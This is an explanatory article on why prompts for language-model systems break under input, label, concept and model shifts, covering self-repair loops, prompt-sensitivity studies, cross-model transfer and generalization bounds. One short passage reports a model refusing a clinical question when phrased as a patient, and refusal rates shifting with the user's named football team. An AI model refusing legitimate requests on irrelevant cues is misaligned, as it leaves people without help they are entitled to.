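# Brittle prompts and self-repair in language-model systems

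## Prompts, shifting inputs and the steps of self-repair

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A prompt is the text sent to the model with each input to specify what the model should do with it. In software, the prompt is usually a template. A developer writes the instructions once, and the program inserts a new input on each run. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, call such a template a prompt program because it accepts varying inputs, as ordinary programs do. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* compares the instructions to a function in a programming language and the input to the function's arguments.

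A company might use a language model to sort its customers' requests for help. A program puts each message into a prompt that asks the model to answer with one word, either "billing" (charges, invoices, refunds) or "technical" (anything in the product that does not work). The program then uses the answer to send the message to the billing team or the engineers. Real prompts are longer. The sample prompt in Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, written for a similar task, has a slot for the customer's message, a list of permitted categories, a series of worked examples, and instructions for formatting the reply so that a few lines of code can extract the category.

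Those lines of code belong to the harness, which is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the control flow. An agent is a model that works in a loop inside a harness, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task ends. The message sorter is not an agent because it makes one call per message, but a system that looked up the customer's account, issued the refund and wrote back would be.

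### Tuning a prompt by hand

The developer of the sorter will probably start with a sentence or two and test the prompt on some old messages. Suppose the model labels "The app crashed and now I've been charged twice" as technical. The billing team handles double charges, so the developer adds a line telling the model to answer billing if a message mentions a charge or a payment. In the next batch, that line wrongly sends "The payment page won't load" to billing, so the developer adds an exception for pages that fail to load. Once the test messages are all sorted correctly, the prompt goes live, and the first complaints start the cycle again. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, call this a "reactive cycle of prompt tinkering". Breunig (2026), in *The Problem is Prompt Debt*, describes how it leads to a prompt so full of exceptions that each new fix may break an instruction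 that used to work.

In statistical terms, the developer is fitting a prompt to a sample of messages. Each message x has a label y, its known correct answer. Let s(p, x, y) equal 1 if prompt p yields y for message x, and 0 otherwise. Testing the prompt on n messages and patching its wording raises the average of s over those messages, but the company cares about the average over future messages.

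The two averages can differ even if nothing in the world changes, because the developer uses the same messages to choose the wording and to judge it. Suppose ten candidate wordings would each sort 80 percent of all messages correctly. Each then has about a one-in-five chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 random messages right. If each wording is tested on its own batch of 20, the chance that at least one of the ten reaches 18 is about nine in ten. A developer who keeps that wording will measure its accuracy as at least 90 percent, although its true accuracy is 80 percent. If all ten wordings share a batch, their errors overlap and the chance is lower, but the winner still tends to look better than it is.

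Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, calls the practice "manual overfitting" because the visible inputs act as a training set and no separate set exists to check the result. Strictly speaking, prompt overfitting occurs when a patch improves results on the tuning examples but worsens them on other cases of the task. The rule about payments did this, unnoticed until the developer happened to try the right message. Dingler also argues that without a written specification there is no quantity to estimate, so "regression" has no meaning. That seems a little strong, since a developer with a settled idea of what counts as billing has a criterion, even if it is unwritten. But nobody can give an unwritten criterion to a program, and this matters a good deal once the program has to do the repairing.

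### Four kinds of change

So far the future messages resemble the old ones. Often they do not. The cases that a developer tuned on come from a source distribution, and the cases that arrive in use come from a target distribution. Each is a joint distribution over pairs of a message x and a label y. Treating the label as a matter of probability, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does, leaves room for messages on which two careful employees would disagree. A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

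P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how common each message is, P(y | x) is how likely each label is to be correct for a given message, P(y) is the share of each label, and P(x | y) is how common each message is among those with a given label. Distribution shift means any difference between the source and target distributions. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts the shifts by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

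Input shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays fixed. The literature mostly calls it covariate shift, a notion that *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces to Shimodaira in 2000. For example, the company launches a phone app, and people who used to send paragraphs now send "u took my money twice". Any employee would still put that message under billing, but the developer's patch depended on the words "charge" and "payment", and the message contains neither.

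After a faulty price update, a company receives many more billing complaints, but each one reads like last year's. This is label shift, in which P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Suppose the prompt classifies 95 percent of technical messages and 80 percent of billing messages correctly. If billing's share of the mail rises from 30 to 70 percent, overall accuracy falls from 90.5 to 84.5 percent, although the prompt, the model and the wording of the complaints have not changed. Ambiguous messages also become more likely to be about billing, so answering "technical" in doubtful cases causes more errors. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses Bayes' theorem to derive a standard correction for classifiers that output probabilities. The correction multiplies each label's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to one. It cannot be applied to a prompt that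 returns only a label, because there are no probabilities to rescale.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). Suppose the company decides that engineers will handle refunds for outages, since they know who lost service. "Please refund me for Tuesday's outage" was billing on Monday and is technical on Friday. *Drift Happens* (2026) defines concept shift as a change in which identical inputs may take different labels at different times. The change can't be detected from the messages alone, because it is recorded only in a memo. Conventional classifiers tend to find this the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is exactly what they estimated from old data. A prompt has an advantage here, because a changed category definition need not mean extensive relabelling, which Anthropic lists among the reasons to use a language model for classification. Adding one sentence to the prompt may be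 enough, provided somebody knows that it is needed.

Changing the model can change the answers even when the messages and their labels stay the same. The new version may reply "Category: billing" where the old one replied "billing", which breaks code that expects one word. Or it may apply the payment rule more literally. OpenAI warns that even snapshots of models within one family can produce different results, and advises developers to pin an application to a fixed snapshot. Pinning helps only until the provider retires the model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days, while preview versions from OpenAI or Google can disappear after two weeks. Some changes come without notice, since providers do not always publish a changelog when they update a hosted model, according to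 *AI Assurance* (2026). A stronger model also does not automatically suit an old prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes cutting over 80 percent of the standing instructions of its coding tool, Claude Code, for its newest models, because the old text over-constrained them.

### The repair loop

Engineers planned for self-repairing software well before language models. Kephart and Chess set out the usual design in 2003, with four steps that draw on a shared store of knowledge: monitor, analyze, plan and execute. *A Domain Driven Design Based Reference Architecture for IoT Systems Engineering* (2026) describes the analysis step as comparing logs and measurements with performance objectives and service agreements. This works well for a server's response time, which is logged, but no log shows whether a customer's message reached the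 right queue.

For a prompt, the loop has five steps: noticing the failure, attributing it to a cause, revising something, verifying the revision and deploying it. Verification before release is an addition to the 2003 design. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) likewise adds a validation phase between planning and execution, and assigns it to a different layer from planning. Teams already follow a similar loop by hand when a model changes. In the procedure that *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes, they run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts behind the failures, repeat until everything passes, and then run regression tests to check that what worked before still works.

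A system has its inputs and outputs, but to notice a failure it also needs labels that show which outputs were wrong. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) stress in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that labels often come late or never. A bank, for example, may confirm fraud only at a later chargeback. At the support desk, an engineer who forwards a stray message to billing supplies a label, but only for mistakes that somebody catches. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), damage from a model update usually goes unnoticed until users complain. A monitor, which watches a running system and raises an alarm, can without labels detect faults of form, such as a reply that is neither of the two permitted words. To detect faults of substance, it needs a verifier to judge an output or a proposed change. The verifier may be a test program, a rule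 or an LLM judge, which is a language model with its own prompt asking whether the answer is right. The judge's prompt is also vulnerable to all four kinds of change.

Failure attribution means finding which step or instruction caused a failure. It uses the failed cases, the prompt, a trace of what the system did, and a record of what changed around it. That record is usually missing. The routing memo went to staff but not to the sorter, and the provider may not have announced any change. Symptoms are a poor guide to the cause, since a jump in messages sorted as billing could mean a real surge or a new model that sorts differently. Input shift and label shift can also look alike, and under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, data alone cannot separate them. Leest and colleagues add that a change in the population can be confused with a fault in how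 it is recorded. If a web form starts cutting messages off after 100 characters, the data looks the same as if customers had started writing shorter messages, but rewording the prompt will not fix the form.

Revision starts with a suspected cause and a set of cases for testing candidate changes. It can change the prompt, the rest of the harness or the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. A prompt optimizer automates prompt revision by searching for a better prompt and scoring each candidate. Dingler points out that such programs assume a written specification and an evaluation set already exist. A deployed system now needs labelled cases from the new conditions, but it seldom has them.

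Verification needs cases that were not used in the revision, old cases that must keep working, and a threshold for passing. After a concept shift, some of the old cases have outdated labels. The regression set still labels "Please refund me for Tuesday's outage" as billing, so a prompt that correctly follows the new policy fails the test and a prompt that ignores it passes. To avoid this, the system would need a way to identify outdated labels.

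Deployment uses the verdict, a way to restore the previous version, and a statement of how much risk is acceptable. A sorter has no information about what a day of misdirected refunds costs the company. In *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines*, Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026) place a policy gate before any repair to decide whether a human must confirm it, and a check afterwards to see whether the system has recovered.

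### Three things called self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for processes that have little to do with one another in practice. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, separate them by when the change happens and how long it lasts. A model can retry one answer, for example by rereading the message about the crash and the double charge and changing "technical" to "billing". The prompt stays the same, so the model may make the same mistake with the next customer who has that complaint. A system can instead revise itself for later inputs, for example by editing the prompt after fifty misrouted messages, and then the next customer benefits. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between adapting during a task and carrying the adaptation over to future ones. A model can also help train a model by generating the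 examples or scores that training uses. That may produce a stronger model, but its weights stay fixed once training ends, even if the company's mail changes.

Repairing a brittle prompt means revising the system for later inputs. Retrying can help detect a problem, since a second attempt that disagrees with the first may indicate one, but it doesn't change the prompt.

### What "without human intervention" can mean

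A system runs unattended if no person approves each change. Such systems still vary widely, because people may have set the terms on which the program works, or the program may set them itself.

| Step | People set the terms | The program sets them too |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It watches for failures that people defined | It decides what counts as a failure |
| Attribute | It picks from a list of known causes | It forms and tests its own explanations |
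| Revise | It searches for changes that raise a given score | It also produces the cases and their labels |
| Verify | It runs tests that people wrote | It writes the tests and chooses the pass mark |
| Deploy | It releases changes within fixed limits | It chooses how far and how fast to release |

Most of what is called self-improvement belongs at least partly in the middle column. The loop that Chen and colleagues formalize is a clear example. In each round, a model receives the current instructions and a summary of recent problems, with its answers, the correct answers and a mark for each, and writes new instructions. These are then scored on a fixed holdout set. No person edits the text, but the correct answers, the scoring rule and the holdout set all come from outside the model. Every batch also comes from the same pool of problems as the holdout set, so the formalized loop covers improvement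 on a stable task but not a task that changes partway through.

Choosing the goal is harder to automate than computing the score. Lee and Kahng argue that purely automatic methods often struggle with complex, implicit intentions, and they want people to define and refine the policy. It is difficult to see an alternative for the outage refunds, since the right queue is whichever one the company chose. But people do not have to write that choice down as a specification. If engineers keep moving outage refunds out of the billing queue, a program could learn the new policy from their corrections, with nobody approving its edits. Such a system would be unattended in the sense above, but it would still get its goal from the staff, one message at a time.

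## How results depend on a prompt's wording and on the model

The wording of a prompt can change the results even if the messages and the sorting policy stay fixed. Suppose the developer of the message sorter replaces "Answer with one word, billing or technical" with "Choose the right category, billing or technical". Both lines mean the same thing to the staff, but the model may sort some messages differently. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which results change across prompts with the same meaning.

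To measure how much results depend on wording, researchers run several differently worded prompts on the same test cases and compute the accuracy of each. They then report the range (the best accuracy minus the worst) or the standard deviation. Some also check whether each prompt ranks a set of models in the same order, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and is near 0 for unrelated ones. The range never shrinks as researchers add prompts, and a single bad prompt can make it large. All of these measures compare averages, so they can miss differences on individual test cases. Two prompts can each get 90 percent of the cases right and still disagree on 20 percent of them, if they fail on different cases.

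### The early measurements

The first studies found very large effects. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) changed only the order of the worked examples in a prompt. According to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often did not suit another. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks and found that the paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

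Larger models did not seem to be less sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites measurements on the Llama 2 chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Gaps this large are extremes from large searches, so a developer who rewords one sentence will probably see a much smaller change.

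### How much of the effect comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models or the scoring methods caused these swings. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three hosted models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates, paraphrased by GPT-4o from the original prompts, that differed in their instructions, option labels and requested reply format. Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice science tests, at school level (ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA) or graduate level (GPQA Diamond). The other three require written answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), competition mathematics problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The models always produced their most probable next token (a word or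 part of a word), so random sampling could not add variation.

The conventional method of scoring multiple-choice questions uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted options, not its written reply, and counts the most probable option as its answer. This can go wrong when a template leads the model to begin with "I have chosen option", because none of the options is then a likely first token. Hua and colleagues instead gave an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the reference answer and the full reply, and had it decide whether the reply matched the reference.

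Under the conventional method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, its mean accuracy was 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.005. (The paper gives the remaining range as 0.17, which is too large for that standard deviation and is probably a typo for 0.017.) The average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

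An LLM judge was not needed on MATH, where the conventional scorer already recognized mathematically equal expressions and was just as stable. Hua and colleagues also found stability in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.018 when they rescored it. This suggests that the variation in some early studies came more from the scoring methods than from the models.

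Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. That seems right for averages on these benchmarks, but individual answers were less stable in their human check. Three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. All 12 replies received the same verdict on 73 percent of the questions overall, and on only 52 percent of those from GPQA Diamond. Any two templates would disagree less often than these figures suggest, since one differing reply in twelve is enough to break the agreement. Still, a system that routes support requests may keep the same average accuracy after a harmless rewording of its prompt but send some customers to a different team.

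The tests also cover a fairly narrow kind of work. Every question had a short reference answer, which the judge could see, and no prompt contained a company policy or was used to run an agent. When a developer rewords a policy, it is often unclear whether the meaning stayed the same, so a change in the output may be a correct response to a changed instruction.

A scoring artifact can be a real failure in a running system. A judge would accept "Category: billing" from the sorter's model, but code that expects one word would break. Su and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested GPT-4o, and had to write a new filter because the standard evaluation software could not extract its answers properly. However, the figure of 0.28 does not estimate how often this happens in products, because it comes from comparing option probabilities, which few products do. The fault is also comparatively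 easy to fix. A developer can write a more tolerant parser or, where the provider allows it, restrict the reply to a list of permitted words.

Sadrieh argues that comparing probabilities can also hide sensitivity. An answer counts as correct as long as the correct option stays slightly more probable than the others, even if the text the model would write changes from a bare label to a paragraph. The two arguments are compatible because the method exaggerates sensitivity when a template makes the listed options unlikely as a next token, and hides it when the options keep their probability ranking but the written reply changes.

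### A single separator

Su and colleagues found that changes much smaller than a paraphrase could affect the scores. They kept the questions and worked examples fixed and changed only the character separating the examples, trying 30 characters including the comma, the number sign and the line break. The table gives the percentage-point gap between the scores with the best and worst characters. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

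| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o's scores on MMLU ranged from 33 to 79 percent depending on the separator character. In some cases a few characters account for most of the spread, so these results contradict Hua and colleagues less than they first appear to. GPT-4o scored at least 65 percent with 27 of the 30 characters. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma 2 scored between 79 and 81.4 percent with every character except the question mark, which lowered its score to 65. In other cases, most characters led to low scores. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 30 percent on CommonsenseQA across all 30 characters and exceeded 50 percent only with the exclamation mark and the line break. A developer who picked a separator at random for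 that model and benchmark would lose about 21 points on average compared with the best one.

Hua and colleagues' objection also applies to this scoring, because Su and colleagues appear to have scored the open models by option probabilities and did not rescore the replies with a judge. But they also have evidence that separators affect how a model processes its input. When Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a key in a list of examples, it scored anywhere from 0 to 95 percent depending on the separator. Its attention score for the correct key was 25 percent higher with a line break than with a space. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its input.

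They also found that adding a line telling the model which character separated the examples raised Llama 3.1 70B's average on CommonsenseQA from 52.2 to 77.8 percent. Training a smaller Llama model on randomly varied separators brought no consistent improvement. But the comparison model, trained normally on the same data, varied by only about one point on MMLU, so there was little left to improve.

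### Newer and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first just asked for the answer, the second told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and the third asked for a single letter. On 1,037 questions, no model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku could also show that any differences were smaller than two percentage points.

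Near-perfect scores left these models little room to improve with a better prompt, but a bad prompt could still have hurt them, and none of the three did. The two smallest models scored around 60 percent, so a prompt could have raised or lowered their scores. Neither showed a significant effect, although their results were too noisy to rule out a small one. A small test can easily make a model seem sensitive to wording, and a developer relying on one could waste time choosing between prompts. On a single exam of 77 questions, one of these two models scored 53, 60 and 70 percent under the three prompts, a significant difference, but on the larger set it scored 63, 62 and 63 percent.

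Wording can still matter for other kinds of behavior. Breunig cites a test in which Claude Opus declined a clinical question all ten times when it was written in a patient's voice, and answered it all ten times when it was written in a physician's voice with the same facts. The two versions are not quite paraphrases, since who is asking may be a legitimate reason to answer differently. Another study he cites is a better example of irrelevant wording. It found that naming the user's favorite football team changed how often a model refused sensitive questions.

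Changes to a prompt's content clearly affect models from 2026. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,118 Lichess chess puzzles, using half to tune prompts and half to test them. The model received the position as text, along with the legal moves, and had to find every move of the solution. All eight models started with the same instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", with formatting rules added when the model wrote its answer as text. Six prompt optimizers then searched for better instructions, useful solved examples or both.

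Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimizer, though the tests did not correct for multiple comparisons. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3 to 33.9 percent. No optimizer raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average, and one lowered it from 31.7 to 23.2 percent by adding solved examples. Luna had reasoning turned on at a low setting, so a prompt's contents can still affect a model that uses reasoning.

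### Why paraphrases change the output

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical explanation. At each layer, a language model represents the prompt as a list of numbers, a vector h. The remaining layers turn h into a probability π(y | h) for each possible next token y. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two vectors, h₀ and h₁, and the difference between them is Δh = h₁ − h₀. For a small difference, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in the log-probability of the correct token by a straight line:

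log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · Δh

The gradient, written ∇, measures how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in h changes. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so within this approximation

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

If either factor on the right is close to zero, the two prompts must give the correct token nearly the same probability. A network can make Δh small by bringing equivalent inputs closer together. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier did this with pictures of the same class through most of its stages, whereas language models moved paraphrases further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but its product with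 the distance still rose, so the probabilities could differ.

This explains only why paraphrases can produce different outputs, because a high upper bound permits a large change without causing one. The straight-line approximation is also least reliable when Δh is large, the case of interest. Liu and Chu tested the causal claim by forcing Δh to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This is rather weak support, since we would expect removing the difference between two internal states to remove much of the difference between the outputs. The study also tested only models with at most 4 billion parameters.

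Some of the measurements are useful even without the theory. Typing errors moved the internal vectors furthest, then stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. A misspelled word in the sorter's prompt could therefore matter more than the choice between "answer" and "reply".

The bound also applies to probabilities, whereas the sorter acts on the most probable label. If a rewording lowers the probability of "billing" from 0.90 to 0.60, the message still goes to the billing team. If it lowers the probability from 0.52 to 0.48, the message goes to the engineers, even though this change is about a fifth as large on the logarithmic scale. Rewording therefore mainly changes the labels of doubtful messages, which may be why an average can stay steady while some individual answers change.

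Sadrieh found that the combination of phrasing and example accounted for 54 percent of the variation in scores per example, and that no single template was best for most examples. A developer who searches for one best wording is therefore unlikely to find one. Sadrieh instead tried to remove the sensitivity by training models on the same example in several phrasings. For 57 percent of a model's parameters, at least two phrasings called for adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the adjustments, the usual remedy, cancelled about a fifth of their size. Much of the signal still agreed across phrasings, since random directions would conflict on 75 percent of the parameters even with only three phrasings.

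One of Sadrieh's methods drops the smallest adjustments, takes the majority direction for each parameter, and averages the adjustments only from phrasings that agree with it. The other drops adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. On tasks that the models had not seen in training, the two methods nearly halved the variation per example with little loss of accuracy. This result applies to the models whose weights Sadrieh trained in full, which had only 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. A company that rents a model through an interface usually cannot train it this way, so it has to accept whatever sensitivity to wording remains.

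### The same prompt on another model

When a provider retires the sorter's model, the company can keep its prompt and switch to a new model. Lesort and colleagues tested such transfers by running the best prompt found for each of seven models, unchanged, on the other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, raised accuracy on all seven others. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 14.5 to 17.6 percent with it, a better result than any optimizer had achieved on DeepSeek directly. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had produced the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered accuracy on five of the seven others.

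The 31 gains are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. Each is a gain over a one-line instruction, so almost any sound chess advice in the borrowed prompt could have helped. Advice about format could have helped too, because the benchmark marks an answer wrong if the program cannot parse it. A company changing models would instead compare its old prompt with one tuned for the new model. Lesort and colleagues also chose the prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles they used to measure transfer, so some of the gains may reflect a lucky fit to those puzzles.

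A prompt's content probably matters too. The best prompts for Flash Lite were short, with about 78 percent of their content being examples and no added formatting instructions. The optimizer that did best on Jev tended to write longer prompts that were mostly chess advice. General advice, such as checking forcing moves first, could plausibly help many models, but a set of examples chosen because it worked on one model may confuse another.

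Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, tested whether prompts shortened for one model also work on others. The task was to translate programming requests into logical formulas. For each of six models, their program kept deleting pieces of a worked example as long as the model's output stayed the same, and on average it removed 65 percent of the text. They then gave each shortened prompt to the other five models. With random sampling switched off, 22 of the 30 pairs of models produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78 percent. If the eight failures are counted as zero, the average is about 57 percent.

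The most heavily cut prompts transferred worst to other models. Llama 3.3 70B needed only about 29 tokens of the example, but other models' average accuracy with that version was 49 percent. A version of about 63 tokens that worked for Qwen2.5 32B worked for no other model. A run with some random sampling left Qwen with a longer version of about 97 tokens, which all five other models could use, with an average accuracy of 93 percent. These results come from one example on one task, so the exact lengths mean little, but they suggest that one model may rely on wording that looks redundant on another. They also help explain why results on transfer disagree, since transfer results depend on whether a prompt carries general guidance or only what one model needs, and on what the researchers compare it with.

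Two models can give the same answers and still rely on different parts of the input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about a passage, then deleted one sentence at a time from the instructions, passage and question, and measured how far each deletion moved the answer. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other's. The figure was 45 percent for the effects of deleting sentences and 17 percent for deleting single words. Part of the gap arises because most models identify the same answers as correct, and it largely disappears among questions that share a correct answer. Even so, the effects of deletions are only moderately similar across models. When one model replaces another, a sentence that the first depended on may barely affect the second,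 even if both score well.

### Prompt debt

Breunig uses the term "prompt debt" for what builds up when developers keep patching a prompt for one model. Many patches correct a tendency the model acquired in training. Suppose the sorter's model tends to label ambiguous messages "technical", so the developer adds "when in doubt, answer billing". A new model without that tendency would follow the same instruction and send too many messages to billing, even though the sorting policy has not changed.

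Developers often repeat an instruction to overcome a model's stubborn habit. Breunig reports that Claude Code's instructions tell the model seven times to return several tool calls in one response, and that a leaked prompt for Anthropic's Fable states one copyright rule six times. An old ChatGPT prompt for images told the model eight times not to add a reply after the picture. These counts show how developers cope, but they don't measure how much damage the repetition does. Breunig also quotes better evidence of damage, Anthropic's own warning that skills (reusable instructions) written for earlier models can degrade Fable's output.

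Brittle prompts cause problems when the model has to change. Breunig cites a study led by researchers at Berkeley, which found that companies stay on older models because newer ones break their agents. He also cites a report by the monitoring company Datadog, which found that GPT-4o was still the most-used model in the traffic it observed in March 2026. Old prompts are unlikely to be the only reason, since a company may also keep a model because it is good enough and already approved.

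Breunig recommends defining the wanted behavior with tests and letting a program search for the prompt, which he says frees an application from any particular model. The chess results suggest a more modest benefit, because a program also found the Flash Lite prompt, which still made five other models worse. A prompt optimizer fits its prompt to a model much as a developer does, but it can repeat the work quickly and cheaply. The chess study's 141 optimization runs and their evaluations cost about $800, or less than $6 per run. Correct answers are free in chess, but the company would still need labelled messages to score each new prompt.

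## Why a prompt tuned on one set of inputs fails on another

Tuning fits a prompt to the inputs it was tested on as well as to the model, so the prompt can fail on different inputs even when the model stays the same.

Suppose the company scores each candidate prompt p for its sorter on N labelled messages and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Let R̂(p) be the share of those N messages that p sorts wrongly. Let R_S(p) and R_T(p) be its error rates over the source and target distributions. The generalization gap is the difference between R_T(p), the error rate in use, and R̂(p), the error rate in tuning. It has two parts:

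R_T(p) − R̂(p) = [R_S(p) − R̂(p)] + [R_T(p) − R_S(p)]

The sampling gap, R_S(p) − R̂(p), exists because N messages are only a sample, and it tends to shrink as N grows. This gap made the best of ten equally good wordings look better than it was. The shift gap, R_T(p) − R_S(p), exists because the source and target distributions differ, so labelling more source messages does not reduce it.

### Bounds on the sampling gap

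If someone fixes a single prompt before looking at the messages, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a sampling gap above ε to exp(−2Nε²). Tuning picks whichever prompt happened to do well, so the limit has to hold for every prompt that could have won. A vocabulary of T tokens allows T^L prompts of L tokens, and the chance that at least one of them has a gap above ε is at most T^L · exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all these prompts at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

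R_S(p) − R̂(p) ≤ √((L ln T + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

For a 50-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and δ = 0.01, L ln T is about 541 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. With 200 labelled messages the bound is 1.17, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. With 10,000 messages it is about 0.17, so a prompt with a 5 percent error rate in tuning could still have an error rate of up to 22 percent over the source distribution. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take about 109,000 labelled messages.

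The bound is this loose because it covers every string of 50 tokens, most of which are gibberish. If the developer wrote ten candidates in advance, ln 10 would replace L ln T, and 200 messages would give a bound of 0.13. But developers usually read the failures and write the next version to fix them, so nobody can list the candidates beforehand. Scoring the finished prompt on fresh messages is easier, because the inequality for a single prompt then applies. With 200 fresh messages, the bound is 0.11.

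*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of the same form with larger constants. For the 50-token prompt and 10,000 examples, it gives about 0.67, four times the figure above. The paper also proves that if a prompt is long enough relative to the number of examples, the gap is large for some model and some task. With 200 examples and the same vocabulary, 50 tokens are enough for a gap of at least 0.5 at least half the time. So no proof could give a useful guarantee at that size for every model and every task. However, this result relies on a model constructed to memorize its examples, and ordinary models may do much better.

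A tighter bound has to use some knowledge of which prompts are plausible. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) use a language model to assign each prompt a probability π before tuning. In this kind of bound, called PAC-Bayes, ln(1/π) replaces L ln T, so natural-sounding prompts need fewer examples. They used 150 to 300 examples to tune prompts for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a probability of about one in 36 million, so ln(1/π) was about 17. L ln T would have been 54 if the prompt were treated as five arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The bound on the error rate was 0.468, and the measured test error was 0.112. A guarantee of less than 47 percent errors doesn't help someone decide whether to deploy the prompt, but most such bounds for small samples exceed 100 percent. According to Madras and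 colleagues, an earlier bound by Akinwande and colleagues came within a few points of the true error on image classification, where far more examples were available.

The same experiment shows a sampling gap. When Madras and colleagues optimized for accuracy alone, they got a 30-word question that listed race, religion and other characteristics and asked about the intent to cause harm. Its error rate rose from 8.7 percent in tuning to 14.1 percent on the test set, while the four-word question's error rate fell from 13.1 to 11.2 percent. The test errors are too close to rank the prompts with confidence, but the longer prompt's advantage in tuning clearly did not carry over.

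All these guarantees assume that the tuning examples and the future inputs come from the same distribution. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) states this requirement explicitly. Its method takes a list of candidate prompts and returns those whose risk stays below a chosen limit with high probability, where the risk can be the average loss or the loss for the worst-served users. The paper also extends some of the bounds to distribution shift. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) separates estimation error from error that more data cannot remove. The irreducible error in that paper comes from the limits of what a prompt can convey and from how the model interprets it. A change in the inputs is a further source of error.

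### Adding a term for the shift

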